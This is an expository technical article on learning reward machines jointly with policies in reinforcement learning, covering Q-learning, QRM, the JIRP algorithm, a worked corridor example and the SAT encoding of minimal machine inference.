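# Learning reward machines and policies together in reinforcement learning, and what the learned machines reveal about a task

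## Rewards that depend on history, and the machines that encode them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program called the agent learns how to act by trial and error. At every step, the agent observes the state of its environment and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward. Nobody shows the agent the right action, so it has to discover which behaviour yields the most reward over time.

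A reward machine is a small finite-state machine that determines when reward arrives in tasks where reward depends on earlier events. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues introduced the idea in *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning* at the 2018 International Conference on Machine Learning. At first, people wrote the machines by hand. Later algorithms infer the machine from the agent's own attempts at the task while the agent is still learning to act. A person can also inspect the inferred machine to try to work out what the task rewards.

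### The Markov decision process

The usual mathematical model of the environment is a Markov decision process. It consists of a finite set S of states with an initial state s_I, a finite set A of actions, a transition function p, a reward function R and a discount factor γ in [0, 1). The probability that action a in state s leads to state s′ is p(s, a, s′). It depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones, which is called the Markov property.

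A policy π assigns to each state a probability for each action. An episode is one attempt at the task, from the initial state until the task ends or the agent reaches a step limit. Its return is the discounted sum r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, so later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 contributes 0.9³, or about 0.73, on the fourth step and about 0.39 on the tenth. The agent looks for an optimal policy, one with the highest expected return. It is not given p or R, so it must learn from the states and rewards it observes.

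In the textbook model the reward is Markovian too: R depends only on the latest transition (s, a, s′).

### A reward that depends on the past

Simple errands break that assumption. Toro Icarte and colleagues illustrate their paper with an office laid out as a grid, where the agent moves one cell at a time and picks up coffee by stepping onto a coffee machine. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) uses a version with 12 columns and 9 rows. The task is to fetch coffee and then go to the office, with a reward of 1 for completing it and 0 for every other step. In a short successful route given in the paper, the agent starts in cell (4, 6), steps left onto the coffee machine at (3, 6), returns to (4, 6), and goes down through (4, 5) to the office at (4, 4).

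Suppose instead that the agent starts in the same cell and walks straight down. It passes through (4, 5) and enters the office by the same move as before, but receives a reward of 0 instead of 1 because it carries no coffee. The latest transition is identical in both episodes, so no function of (s, a, s′) can return both rewards. Such a reward is non-Markovian, which means that R must take the whole sequence of states and actions as its input.

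Like the reward, the policy needs to depend on history. In cell (4, 6), the agent should go left if it has no coffee and down if it does. A policy that depends only on the cell must use the same action probabilities on both visits, so it cannot follow the four-step route reliably. A policy that chooses randomly between left and down there would eventually succeed, but with a lower discounted reward.

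*Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards* (Thiébaux, Gretton and colleagues, 2011) gives less artificial examples. A health-care robot might earn a reward for making sure that a patient takes a pill exactly once every eight hours, or for visiting all the rooms of a ward in a given order. The paper is about planning, where the transition probabilities are known, and it traces the general model to a 1996 paper by Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove. The traditional remedy is to enlarge the state until it holds enough of the history. If only the first achievement of a goal should earn a reward, one extra bit that records whether the goal has already been true is enough. In general, though, Thiébaux and colleagues warn that choosing the extra information by hand can be very difficult, and every unnecessary distinction adds states that slow down many solution methods. Bacchus, Boutilier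 and Grove therefore generated the enlarged process automatically from a formula in temporal logic, a language for statements such as "p has held ever since q".

### Events, labels and traces

A reward machine also supplies the missing memory, in terms of a small finite set of events called P. An event is an atomic proposition, a statement that is true or false at a given step, such as "at the coffee machine". In the office grid, P has eight members: coffee, mail, office, decoration (an ornament that the agent breaks by stepping on it) and four marked places A, B, C and D.

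A label is the set of events that are true at one step. The labelling function L: S × A × S → 2^P assigns a label to every transition of the environment. Here 2^P is the set of all subsets of P, which are the possible labels. For example, the step left from (4, 6) to (3, 6) has the label {coffee}, and a step onto an unmarked cell has the empty label ∅.

An episode of k steps yields a label sequence λ = ℓ₁…ℓₖ and a reward sequence ρ = r₁…rₖ, and the pair (λ, ρ) is its trace. For the successful route the labels are {coffee}, ∅, ∅, {office} and the rewards 0, 0, 0, 1. (Conventions differ a little. Parac and colleagues label the initial state as well, which puts one more ∅ in front.)

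The events must be chosen so that the labels retain enough of each episode to determine its rewards. If coffee is not among the events, for example, no rule over labels can depend on whether the agent has fetched any. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026) points out that without a suitable labelling function, reward machines cannot represent even Markovian tasks.

### The machine itself

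*Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Gavran and colleagues, 2019) defines a reward machine as a tuple (V, v_I, 2^P, ℝ, δ, σ). V is a finite, non-empty set of machine states, and v_I is the initial state. The input alphabet 2^P contains the labels the machine reads, and the output alphabet ℝ, the real numbers, contains the rewards it outputs. The transition function δ: V × 2^P → V gives the next machine state, and the output function σ: V × 2^P → ℝ gives the reward. In automata theory this is a Mealy machine, a deterministic finite-state machine whose output depends on its current state and input.

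The coffee task needs only two events and three machine states. Each entry in the table gives the next machine state and the reward.

| Machine state | ∅ | {coffee} | {office} | {coffee, office} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v₀ (initial): no coffee yet | v₀, 0 | v₁, 0 | v₀, 0 | v₁, 0 |
| v₁: has coffee | v₁, 0 | v₁, 0 | v₂, 1 | v₂, 1 |
| v₂: delivered | v₂, 0 | v₂, 0 | v₂, 0 | v₂, 0 |

The last column is there because δ and σ must have a value for every label. No cell of this grid is both coffee machine and office, so those entries are never used and could be different.

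On the labels {coffee}, ∅, ∅, {office}, the machine passes through v₀, v₁, v₁, v₁, v₂ and outputs 0, 0, 0, 1. If the agent instead goes down to the office first and then back up and left to the coffee machine, the labels are ∅, {office}, ∅, ∅, {coffee}. The machine stays in v₀ for the first four labels and moves to v₁ on the fifth, and all five outputs are 0 because the agent visited the two places in the wrong order. The machine is now in v₁, so the agent would earn the reward if it went back to the office.

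A machine encodes an environment's reward function if, given the labels of any trajectory, it outputs exactly the rewards that the environment gives. Published definitions vary. In the 2018 paper, each transition outputs a reward function over environment transitions, and a "simple" reward machine is the special case where each transition outputs a number. *Reward Machines*, a later article by the same group (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020), attaches the reward functions to the machine states and adds terminal states, such as v₂ would be, that end the episode.

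Other tasks need only slightly larger machines. The original example in the 2018 paper forbids the agent from breaking any decoration, which needs a fourth state from which no reward is reachable. Visiting A, B, C and D in that order also takes four states. Delivering both coffee and mail takes five, because the agent may collect them in either order and the machine needs a branch for each. Reward machines can express sequences, loops, branches and prohibitions, but not unlimited counting.

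### The product of environment and machine

Since δ is deterministic and the agent observes the labels, an agent that has the machine can keep track of the machine state as it moves. It can then base its decisions on the pair (s, v) of environment state and machine state. These pairs form a new Markov decision process, the product, with state set S × V, initial state (s_I, v_I) and the same actions and discount factor as before. Its transitions and rewards are:

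- p′((s, v), a, (s′, v′)) = p(s, a, s′) if v′ = δ(v, L(s, a, s′)), and 0 otherwise;
- R′((s, v), a, (s′, v′)) = σ(v, L(s, a, s′)).

The environment state in the pair follows its original dynamics, and the label determines how the machine state changes. The reward depends only on v, s, a and s′, so it is Markovian in the product.

Moving down from (4, 5) with the machine in v₀ leads to the pair ((4, 4), v₀) and gives a reward of 0. The same move with the machine in v₁ leads to ((4, 4), v₂) and gives a reward of 1. The two steps look identical on the grid but are now different transitions. The dilemma in cell (4, 6) also disappears, because a policy can now choose left in ((4, 6), v₀) and down in ((4, 6), v₁).

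Xu and colleagues prove that any policy for the product achieves the same expected reward in the original process. A method that finds optimal policies for ordinary Markov decision processes therefore also solves the history-dependent task when run on the product.

Pairing each grid cell with a machine state enlarges the state set from 108 cells to 324 pairs. Storing the history itself would take far more states. Three labels matter for the coffee task on this grid, so there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 conceivable label sequences of ten steps, and the machine sorts all of them into three classes. Three classes are enough because two histories that end in the same machine state earn the same rewards from then on, whenever the same labels follow.

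### Why the machine may have to be learned

Toro Icarte and colleagues observed that reinforcement learning research usually treats the reward function as a black box that the agent can only query, even though someone has to program it, including for agents that act in the real world. If the programmer writes the reward function as a reward machine and shows it to the agent, the agent can exploit its structure. Their algorithm, q-learning for reward machines (QRM), does this by learning a separate estimate of future reward for each machine state.

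This requires someone who can write the machine. Xu and colleagues consider this unrealistic in many practical situations, because the relations between the parts of a task are often implicit and unknown to the agent. Even a person who knows the reward function may struggle to encode it. Their example is a self-driving car that must stop for exactly one time unit at intersections when it is on an ordinary road, and must not stop at them when it is on a priority road. A driver can state these rules in a sentence, but the machine has to distinguish a car on a priority road, a car on an ordinary road, a car that has already stopped at the present intersection and a car that has broken a rule, with the right transition for every label in each case.

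Creus Castanver, Mohamed and colleagues (2025), in *ARM-FM*, likewise blame the complexity of manual, expert-driven design for keeping reward machines confined to task-specific applications. They have a large pretrained model write the machine, along with program code for the labelling function, from a description in words and a picture of the environment. A second model criticises the draft, and a person may correct it. *RM-VLM* (2026) also starts from natural-language descriptions of the task. Both approaches still need a person who can say what the task is. An agent that infers the machine from its own traces needs only labels and rewards, and so it may recover a rule that nobody has put into words. (Somebody must still supply the events, in most of this work.)

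Inferring a reward machine does not fix a badly chosen reward. A designer may forget to penalise an unwanted side effect, and Toro Icarte and colleagues concede in their later article that reward machines in general do not solve that problem. A machine that fits faulty rewards will contain the same fault, though a reader has some chance of noticing it there.

Joint inference of reward machines and policies (JIRP), an algorithm by Xu and colleagues, starts with a guess at the reward machine and infers a new one when an episode's rewards contradict the guess.

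## How the policy and the machine are learned together

JIRP uses QRM, a version of Q-learning for tasks with reward machines, to learn a policy for its current estimate of the machine.

### Q-learning

Watkins proposed q-learning in 1989. The agent keeps a q-function, which gives for each environment state s and action a an estimate q(s, a) of the return it can expect if it takes a in s and acts optimally from then on. In the simplest case the q-function is a table. The office grid has 108 cells and four moves, so its table has 432 entries, and all of them can start at 0. After every step the agent corrects one entry:

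q(s, a) ← q(s, a) + α · [r + γ · max_a′ q(s′, a′) − q(s, a)]

The target, r + γ · max_a′ q(s′, a′), is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state, as estimated in the agent's table. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, determines how far the entry moves towards the target. With α = 0.5 it moves halfway. If the step ends the task, the target is r, because no further reward can follow.

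The agent usually takes the action with the highest entry, but with a small probability ε it picks one at random, so it keeps trying actions that look bad. Because the target uses the best next action, whatever the agent does next, the table approaches the values of the optimal policy even while the agent behaves differently. Methods with this property are called off-policy. QRM depends on this property to let an agent learn what to do with coffee while it has none.

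Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that the table converges to the optimal values with probability 1. Their proof needs Markovian rewards of bounded size, and an agent that tries every action in every state infinitely often. The learning rates for each entry must also shrink at a suitable pace, so that their sum is infinite but the sum of their squares is finite. (Experimenters do not always respect that last condition. In their grid experiments, Toro Icarte and colleagues kept α at 1, so each new target simply replaced the old entry.)

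If the table distinguishes only grid cells, the coffee task violates the requirement that rewards be Markovian. The entry for moving down from (4, 5) starts at 0. With α = 0.5 and episodes that end at the office, a delivery raises the entry to 0.5, a visit without coffee lowers it to 0.25, the next delivery raises it to 0.625, and it never converges.

### One q-function for each machine state

QRM keeps a separate q-function q^v for every machine state v, which means three tables for the coffee task. An episode goes as follows in the version that Xu and colleagues give:

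1. The environment starts in s_I and the machine in v_I. The trace is empty.
2. The agent picks an action a in the current state s, using the q-function q^v of the current machine state v and making a random choice with probability ε.
3. It carries out the action and observes the next state s′. The labelling function gives the label ℓ = L(s, a, s′), and the machine moves to v′ = δ(v, ℓ).
4. The agent updates q^v(s, a) with the target r + γ · max_a′ q^v′(s′, a′), where r = σ(v, ℓ).
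5. For every other machine state u, the algorithm works out what the machine would have done from there. It would have moved to u′ = δ(u, ℓ) and output σ(u, ℓ), so the algorithm updates q^u(s, a) with the target σ(u, ℓ) + γ · max_a′ q^u′(s′, a′).
6. The algorithm appends ℓ and r to the trace and goes back to step 2, until the episode reaches its step limit.

Unlike ordinary q-learning on pairs of environment state and machine state, QRM also makes updates for the machine states the agent is not in. These updates are valid because the machine does not affect where an action takes the agent. A step down from (4, 5) leads to (4, 4) with or without coffee, so QRM can calculate from one observed move what would have followed in each machine state.

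Suppose that α = 0.5, γ = 0.9 and all entries are 0. The agent, which has no coffee, walks down from (4, 6) to (4, 5) and then into the office. The first step changes nothing. The second has the label {office}, and QRM updates the entry for "down from (4, 5)" in all three tables:

| Machine state | Reward | Next machine state | New entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| v₀: no coffee yet | 0 | v₀ | 0 + 0.5 · (0 + 0.9 · 0 − 0) = 0 |
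| v₁: has coffee | 1 | v₂ | 0 + 0.5 · (1 + 0.9 · 0 − 0) = 0.5 |
| v₂: delivered | 0 | v₂ | 0 + 0.5 · (0 + 0.9 · 0 − 0) = 0 |

The agent earned no reward, but its table for v₁ now gives this step a positive value when the agent has coffee. The table for v₀ still gives the step a value of 0 because the agent has not yet gone back for coffee and delivered it after taking this step. The optimal value in v₀ is 0.9⁶, or about 0.53, since the agent could make that delivery six steps later.

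If the agent repeats the same walk in a second episode, the step from (4, 6) to (4, 5) raises its entry for v₁ to 0.5 · 0.9 · 0.5 = 0.225, and the step into the office raises its own entry for v₁ to 0.75. In a third episode, the agent steps onto the coffee machine at (3, 6) and back to (4, 6). The reward machine is now in v₁, where the highest entries are for moving down from (4, 6) and down again from (4, 5). Unless a random move intervenes, the agent delivers the coffee the first time it has any. Toro Icarte and colleagues make this point with the same errand. From a trip to the office without coffee, they note, ordinary q-learning on the pairs would learn only that the office is a bad place to look for coffee.

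Values pass from one table to another through the target. When the agent stepped back from the coffee machine in the third episode, the entry for that move in the table q^v₁ rose to 0.5 · 0.9 · 0.225, or about 0.10. The next time the agent steps left onto the coffee machine from (4, 6), the reward machine moves from v₀ to v₁, so the target for q^v₀ uses the highest entry of q^v₁ at (3, 6). This raises the entry for "left from (4, 6)" in q^v₀ to about 0.05, the first positive value in that table. From then on, the agent prefers to fetch coffee at the start of an episode.

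Each of these updates is an ordinary q-learning update on a pair (s, v), as Toro Icarte and colleagues show in their proof that QRM converges. Watkins and Dayan had already sketched why their convergence argument still holds when the agent changes many entries per step. QRM needs more computation, because every step requires one update per machine state. Toro Icarte and colleagues ran the updates in parallel, and they suggest updating only a random subset at each step when there are very many machine states. They also shared experience between tasks. An agent that alternated between fetching coffee, patrolling A to D, and delivering coffee and mail would keep 13 q-functions and update all of them whichever task it was doing.

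### The JIRP loop

JIRP wraps QRM in an outer loop that infers the machine. The learner begins with a hypothesis machine H, a q-function for each of its states, and an empty sample X. It runs an episode of QRM as though H were the true machine and gets a trace (λ, ρ), where λ is the label sequence and ρ is the sequence of rewards the environment gave. It then feeds λ to H and compares the output H(λ) with ρ.

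If the two agree at every step, the learner keeps H and starts the next episode. If they differ anywhere, the trace is a counterexample. The learner adds it to X, infers a new minimal machine that reproduces the rewards of every trace in X, and resets the q-functions to their initial values. A solver for logical formulas can find such a machine by trying machines with one state, then two, and so on. If the machine didn't have to be minimal, the learner could choose one that simply memorises the traces in X.

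X contains only counterexamples. An episode that H predicts correctly affects the q-functions, but JIRP does not keep its trace. This limits the size of the inference problem, but a later machine may contradict an episode the agent has already experienced. The agent then has to repeat the experience before the learner can use it.

Only step 4 of QRM changes when it runs inside JIRP: the agent uses the reward it has just received from the environment instead of the machine's output. Step 5 still uses the output of H, because the agent observes no reward for the other machine states. When H is wrong, the agent learns partly from real rewards and partly from rewards that the environment would not have given.

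### A run by hand

A smaller version of the coffee task takes place in a corridor of three cells, with the coffee machine on the left, the starting cell in the middle and the office on the right. The agent can move left, move right or wait. As before, it earns 1 for the first delivery of coffee and 0 for everything else. In the traces below, "c" stands for the label {coffee}, "o" for {office} and "-" for the empty label, and the rewards follow the semicolon. JIRP stores the whole episode when it contradicts the hypothesis machine, and in the office experiments of Xu and colleagues an episode could be 1,000 steps long. To keep the example readable, each trace here stops at the first reward that the hypothesis machine gets wrong.

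When several minimal machines fit, the choice among them is arbitrary, so this is one possible run:

| Hypothesis machine | Machine states | Counterexample | Last reward: predicted, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing pays | 1 | (-, c, -, o; 0, 0, 0, 1) | 0, 1 |
| The office pays | 1 | (o; 0) | 1, 0 |
| The office pays once the agent has done anything else | 2 | (-, o; 0, 0) | 1, 0 |
| The office pays at every step once the agent has had coffee | 2 | (c, -, o, o; 0, 0, 1, 0) | 1, 0 |
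| The office pays once for each coffee | 2 | (c, -, o, -, c, -, o; 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 1, 0 |

While the learner's machine outputs a reward of 0 for every label, every q-value stays at 0 and the agent moves at random. Eventually the agent waits, goes left, comes back and goes right, and receives a reward of 1 where the machine predicted 0. A one-state machine has one output per label, so to fit this trace it must output 0 for "-", 0 for "c" and 1 for "o". The only one-state candidate left is the machine that gives a reward of 1 whenever the agent reaches the office.

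As soon as the agent goes straight to the office, it produces the trace (o; 0), which contradicts this machine. The agent may well have taken this route before, but JIRP did not keep the trace because the earlier machine predicted its reward correctly. The new machine must give a reward of 0 for reaching the office at the start of an episode and 1 for reaching it after the labels -, c, -. A single state cannot give both rewards, so the machine needs an initial state that gives 0 at the office and a second state that gives 1, and the labels -, c, - must lead from the initial state to the second.

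The sample imposes only this condition. Of the 16 ways to wire the transitions for "-" and "c" between two machine states, eight meet it. In six of those eight, a single empty label is enough to reach the rewarding state, so the agent can wait instead of getting coffee. All eight machines have two states, so choosing the smallest machine does not favor the sensible ones.

Suppose the solver returns the machine in which any step other than a step into the office leads to the rewarding state, which outputs 1 for entering the office, and the machine then stays there. With α = 0.5 and fresh q-functions, the agent goes right at once and remains in the office for the rest of the episode. The machine stays in its initial state and correctly predicts a reward of 0 throughout. But QRM also updates the q-function of the rewarding state using the machine's output of 1, so the entry for going right from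 the starting cell becomes 0.5, even though the environment has given no reward to support this value. In the next episode the agent happens to wait for one step, which puts the machine in the rewarding state. Going right has the highest value in that state, so the agent goes right and receives 0. The resulting trace, (-, o; 0, 0), refutes the machine, and the agent produced it by pursuing a reward that the machine wrongly predicted. A machine that wrongly predicts 0 gives the agent no such incentive, so random moves have to uncover the mistake.

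With (-, o; 0, 0) in the sample, an empty label at the start must leave the machine in its initial state. This rules out all six machines in which waiting can lead to the state where delivery is rewarded, so only coffee can lead there. Two machines remain, one in which a second cup of coffee has no effect and one in which it cancels the first. The table is based on the assumption that the solver picks the machine in which it has no effect. If the solver picked the other, an episode in which the agent waits at the coffee machine before delivering would refute that choice.

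The last two counterexamples cover what happens after a delivery. In one, the agent stays in the office and earns nothing more, so the machine must leave the rewarding state when it gives the reward. A two-state machine could only return to its initial state, and would then reward a second delivery. In the other counterexample, the second delivery earns nothing, so no two-state machine fits all five traces. The next inference returns a machine with three states, the same number as the true machine.

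The true machine is still not the only one that fits all five traces. Another three-state machine, in which the agent forfeits the reward by visiting the office before it has coffee, fits them too. The trace (o, -, c, -, o; 0, 0, 0, 0, 1) would rule it out, but an agent that has learned to fetch coffee first produces this trace only through a series of random moves. As Parac and colleagues describe more generally, when a policy exploits the current machine, its traces concentrate on near-optimal paths, and the learner lacks the incomplete and dead-end traces it needs to find the other paths. In the corridor the error would hardly harm the policy, since the quickest way to deliver coffee is to fetch it before going to the office, but it would matter more to a person who read the machine as a description of the task.

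### Counterexamples in batches

Inferring a machine takes a lot of computation, and JIRP as described so far does it after every counterexample. The version Xu and colleagues used in their experiments collects counterexamples in a separate set and checks that set only every N episodes. If it is not empty, the learner adds all of it to the sample and infers one new machine. They chose N = 100 for the driving task, with episodes of 100 steps, and N = 30 for the office task, with episodes of up to 1,000 steps. If every office episode ran to its limit, the learner would replace its machine at most once every 30,000 steps.

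Adding counterexamples in batches can also keep the learner from adopting some wrong machines. Suppose its current machine gives a reward whenever the agent reaches the office. Before the next inference, the agent goes straight to the office in one episode and waits a step first in another. Neither trip earns a reward, so both traces contradict the machine and enter the sample together. The solver then never proposes a machine in which waiting can take the place of getting coffee. Batching would not have helped in the same way while the learner held a machine that never gives a reward, because that machine predicts every unsuccessful trip correctly and only deliveries are counterexamples.

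The drawback is that between inferences, the agent keeps acting and learning under a machine that it may already have refuted. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) describes a similar loop that avoids some inferences in another way. When a counterexample arrives, its algorithm first tries to repair the current machine by shifting the reward values it outputs, and infers a new machine only if no such shift fits the sample.

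### Carrying q-functions over to the new machine

Resetting all q-functions to their initial values after each inference discards much of what the agent has learned. An agent that has learned the way to the office should not have to relearn it when the learner revises the part of the machine that involves coffee. But the new machine has new states, so the learner needs a rule for deciding which of the old q-functions to assign to them.

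Xu and colleagues base the rule on equivalence of machine states. For a reward machine A and a state v of A, let A[v] be the same machine started in v. A state v of A and a state w of another machine B are equivalent, written v ~ w, if A[v](λ) = B[w](λ) for every label sequence λ. Equivalent states give the same rewards from then on, whatever happens. Although there are infinitely many label sequences, one can check equivalence in finitely many steps by starting from the pair (v, w), following each label in both machines at once and comparing the outputs. The check ends because there are only finitely many pairs to visit.

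After an inference, the learner copies the q-function of each old machine state to the equivalent new one, if there is one. The remaining new states start afresh. (A minimal machine never contains two equivalent states, since merging them would give a smaller machine with the same outputs. So each new state has at most one old q-function to inherit.)

The justification is a theorem about optimal values. If A and B both encode the reward function of the same environment and v ~ w, then the optimal q-functions for v and w are identical in every environment state and for every action. Xu and colleagues prove it by induction on the number of steps the agent still has. Let q_k^v(s, a) be the best return obtainable in k steps, starting with action a in state s while the machine is in v. With no steps left it is 0, and otherwise

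q_k^v(s, a) = Σ_s′ p(s, a, s′) · [σ(v, ℓ) + γ · max_a′ q_{k−1}^v′(s′, a′)],

where ℓ = L(s, a, s′) and v′ = δ(v, ℓ). Equivalent machine states give the same reward for ℓ, or the one-label sequence ℓ would tell them apart. They also move to equivalent machine states, because any sequence that distinguished the successors would distinguish v from w once ℓ was put in front of it. So if the values for k − 1 steps agree for all equivalent pairs, the two sides of the formula agree term by term for k steps. As k grows, the values converge to the optimal q-functions, which must therefore agree as well.

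In the corridor, three successive hypothesis machines have equivalent states. The first machine has only one state, the second can reach its rewarding state by waiting, and the third can reach its rewarding state only after coffee. From then on, each of these three states outputs 1 for every step into the office and 0 for anything else, so the learner would pass the same q-function from one machine to the next. The initial states of the second and third machines are not equivalent, because the sequence -, o earns a reward in the second but not in the third.

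This example also shows that the theorem has little bearing on the values JIRP copies. The theorem concerns optimal q-functions under machines that encode the true reward, and during most of the run the q-functions are not optimal and the machines do not encode the true reward. The proof by induction does not require the machines to be correct, so equivalent states in two wrong machines also have equal optimal values. But those values are optimal for rewards that the environment does not give, and the agent has not learned them. While the learner's machine gave a reward for being in the office, the agent updated its only q-function with observed rewards, so after a few trips without coffee the entry for going right would be 0. The learner would copy this 0, although the optimal value under that machine is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, since an agent could stand in the office and collect a reward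 at every step.

When the machine next changes, the copied q-function would include the invented reward for entering the office. This would help here, because going right with coffee is the correct action, but in another task the invented reward could just as easily favor the wrong action. The damage is temporary in principle, because q-learning can correct any starting values, and Xu and colleagues prove that JIRP keeps its convergence guarantee when it transfers q-functions and batches counterexamples.

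Two machine states are equivalent only if they give the same rewards for every possible future sequence, so a correction late in a task affects every machine state from which the corrected part can be reached. When the learner discovers that lingering in the office gives no reward, the new rewarding state differs from the old one on the sequence o, o, and the agent loses what it had learned about getting to the office with coffee. The optimal value of going right with coffee is 10 under the old machine, about 2.9 under the machine that gives a reward once for each coffee, and 1 under the true machine. Going right is the correct action in all three cases, but the rule compares only rewards, so nothing is copied. The method can keep more after a correction early in a task, since the machine states after it may be unchanged.

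Other algorithms handle the change of machine differently. In *Learning Reward Machines* (2021), the agent learns a new policy from scratch whenever a better machine replaces the old one. *Induction and Exploitation of Subgoal Automata for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) attaches q-functions to the formulas on its automaton's transitions, such as "at the office", and can initialise the q-function for a new formula from that of a similar one. An agent that knows how to reach the office could therefore keep that skill even if the rewards after delivery turn out to be different.

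## Inferring the smallest machine that fits the recorded traces

Whenever its sample of counterexamples grows, JIRP must find the smallest reward machine that fits the new sample. Xu and colleagues call this task passive learning of reward machines. It is passive because the inference algorithm uses only the traces it is given and, unlike query-learning algorithms, cannot request the rewards for other label sequences.

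A machine that only memorised the traces would have no basis for predicting the reward of any new sequence. Limiting the number of states forces different histories to share a state, so the machine predicts the same future rewards for all of them. Xu and colleagues describe the preference for the smallest machine as a form of Occam's razor.

Preferring the smallest machine also keeps JIRP from replacing its machine forever. The true machine fits every trace, so a smallest consistent machine never has more states than the true one. For a given set of labels and rewards, only finitely many machines are that small, and each counterexample permanently rules out at least the current one. Without this limit on size, the learner could keep switching machines indefinitely.

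### Why the problem is hard

Deciding whether a sample X has a consistent machine with at most k states is NP-complete. A proposed machine is easy to check by running it on the traces. But an algorithm that always solved this problem in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the input size, would yield a polynomial-time algorithm for every problem whose solutions can be checked in polynomial time. Most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists, a conjecture written as P ≠ NP.

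Xu and colleagues attribute the result to E. Mark Gold, who published it in 1978 for Mealy machines where an observer sees only the last output for each input string. The web page *minimum inferred finite state automaton* (2016) reconstructs his proof, which translates a logic puzzle into data of this kind. The puzzle is to decide whether the variables in a formula can be set to true or false so that every clause is satisfied. The formula has as many clauses as variables, and each clause contains either only plain variables or only negated ones. Gold's data force the machine to have one state for each variable. The string that stands for a clause must lead to the state of a variable in that clause, and a plain clause and a negated clause cannot lead to the same state. Anyone who finds the machine can therefore solve the puzzle by making a variable true if plain clauses lead to its state and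 false if negated ones do.

JIRP observes the reward at every step, but in the worst case this does not make its task easier. *Learning deterministic finite-state machines from the prefixes of a single string* (Dumitru, Yoshinaka and Shinohara, 2026) reviews a 2020 proof by Zhang in which every output is visible, and the proof is easy to adapt to reward machines. Suppose an agent enters one of several rooms, which earns nothing, and then presses a button. Each button is present in exactly two rooms, and pressing it earns 1 in one of them and 0 in the other. The sample contains all of these two-step traces.

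If two rooms have a button in common, the machine must be in a different state after the agent enters one than after it enters the other, or it can't predict the rewards. Rooms without a common button can share a state. The rooms and buttons form a graph in which each room is a dot and each button is a line between its two rooms. A consistent machine with k states exists exactly when the dots can be coloured with k colours so that no line joins two dots of the same colour. Graph colouring is one of the 21 problems that Richard Karp proved NP-complete in 1972, so finding the smallest reward machine is at least as hard.

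Dumitru and colleagues prove that the problem remains NP-complete with only two labels and two outputs, even if the sample consists of a single trace. They also prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a machine whose size is at most some fixed power of the smallest size, such as its square or cube. They prove this second result for samples of several traces and leave the single-trace case open. These results concern the worst case, and the samples a particular agent collects may be much easier.

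### The problem as a logical formula

The exact method uses a SAT solver, a program that takes a formula with true-or-false variables and either finds values that make it true or proves that none exist. For each number of states k, starting at 1, the learner builds a formula φ_k that can be made true exactly when some machine with k states fits the sample. The learner stops at the first k for which the solver finds values that make φ_k true. Those values describe a smallest machine that fits the sample.

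Binary search over the number of states k also works, because adding an unreachable state to a consistent machine leaves it consistent. After a new counterexample is added to the sample, the search can start from the size of the previous machine, since any size too small for the old sample is also too small for the larger one.

Meshkat Alsadat, Gaglione and colleagues (2024), in *Using Large Language Models to Automate and Expedite Reinforcement Learning with Reward Machine*, write the formula out in full. (Their algorithm also takes suggestions about the task from a language model, which add further clauses.) It has three kinds of variables:

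- d(p, ℓ, q) is true if the machine moves from state p to state q on label ℓ.
- y(p, ℓ, r) is true if the machine outputs the reward r on label ℓ in state p. Only rewards that occur in the sample are candidates for r.
- x(λ, q) is true if the machine is in state q after reading λ. Here λ is a prefix, which means a beginning of some label sequence in the sample. The empty prefix ε is one of them.

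Five groups of clauses connect the variables:

1. For every state p and label ℓ, at least one of the variables d(p, ℓ, q) is true, and no two of them are true together. This makes δ a function.
2. The same holds for the variables y(p, ℓ, r), which makes σ a function.
3. x(ε, v_I) is true, and x(ε, p) is false for every other state p.
4. For every non-empty prefix λℓ and all states p and q: if x(λ, p) and d(p, ℓ, q) are true, then x(λℓ, q) is true. This makes the variables x follow the machine's run.
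5. For every non-empty prefix λℓ whose last observed reward is r, and every state p: if x(λ, p) is true, then y(p, ℓ, r) is true. This makes the outputs match the rewards.

Meshkat Alsadat and colleagues prove by induction on prefix length that any machine read off from values that satisfy the clauses reproduces the sample. The clauses allow x(λ, q) to be true for a state q that the machine does not reach after λ, but an extra true x only adds requirements under groups 4 and 5, so it cannot make an inconsistent machine satisfy the clauses.

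### Two traces from the corridor

The hand-run corridor example gives a sample small enough to solve on paper. The sample contains two traces, a successful delivery, (-, c, -, o; 0, 0, 0, 1), and a trip straight to the office, (o; 0).

With k = 1, the only state is v₀ and every transition leads back to it, so x(λ, v₀) is true for every prefix λ. Group 5 then requires y(v₀, o, 0) because of the short trace and y(v₀, o, 1) because of the last step of the long one. Group 2 forbids both from being true, so φ₁ is unsatisfiable.

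With k = 2, the machine has a second state, v₁, but still starts in v₀. The short trace therefore makes y(v₀, o, 0) true, and so y(v₀, o, 1) false. If the machine were in v₀ after "-, c, -", group 5 would require y(v₀, o, 1), so it must be in v₁ then, with y(v₁, o, 1) true. This happens if, for example, d(v₀, -, v₀), d(v₀, c, v₁) and d(v₁, -, v₁) are true, so that only coffee leads to v₁. All the clauses can then hold, so φ₂ is satisfiable and the smallest consistent machine has two states.

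### Several machines of the smallest size

The solver returns one machine and doesn't indicate how many others it could have returned. With two states, three labels and two possible rewards, there are 4,096 ways to fill in δ and σ, and 96 of them fit the two traces. Any two of these 96 machines assign different rewards to at least one label sequence, so no two are the same machine with its states renamed.

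Further traces reduce the number of two-state machines that fit. After the third trace from the run worked by hand, (-, o; 0, 0), 16 remain, and after the fourth, (c, -, o, o; 0, 0, 1, 0), eight remain. The fifth rules out all eight, so the learner moves to three states, where several machines again fit the traces.

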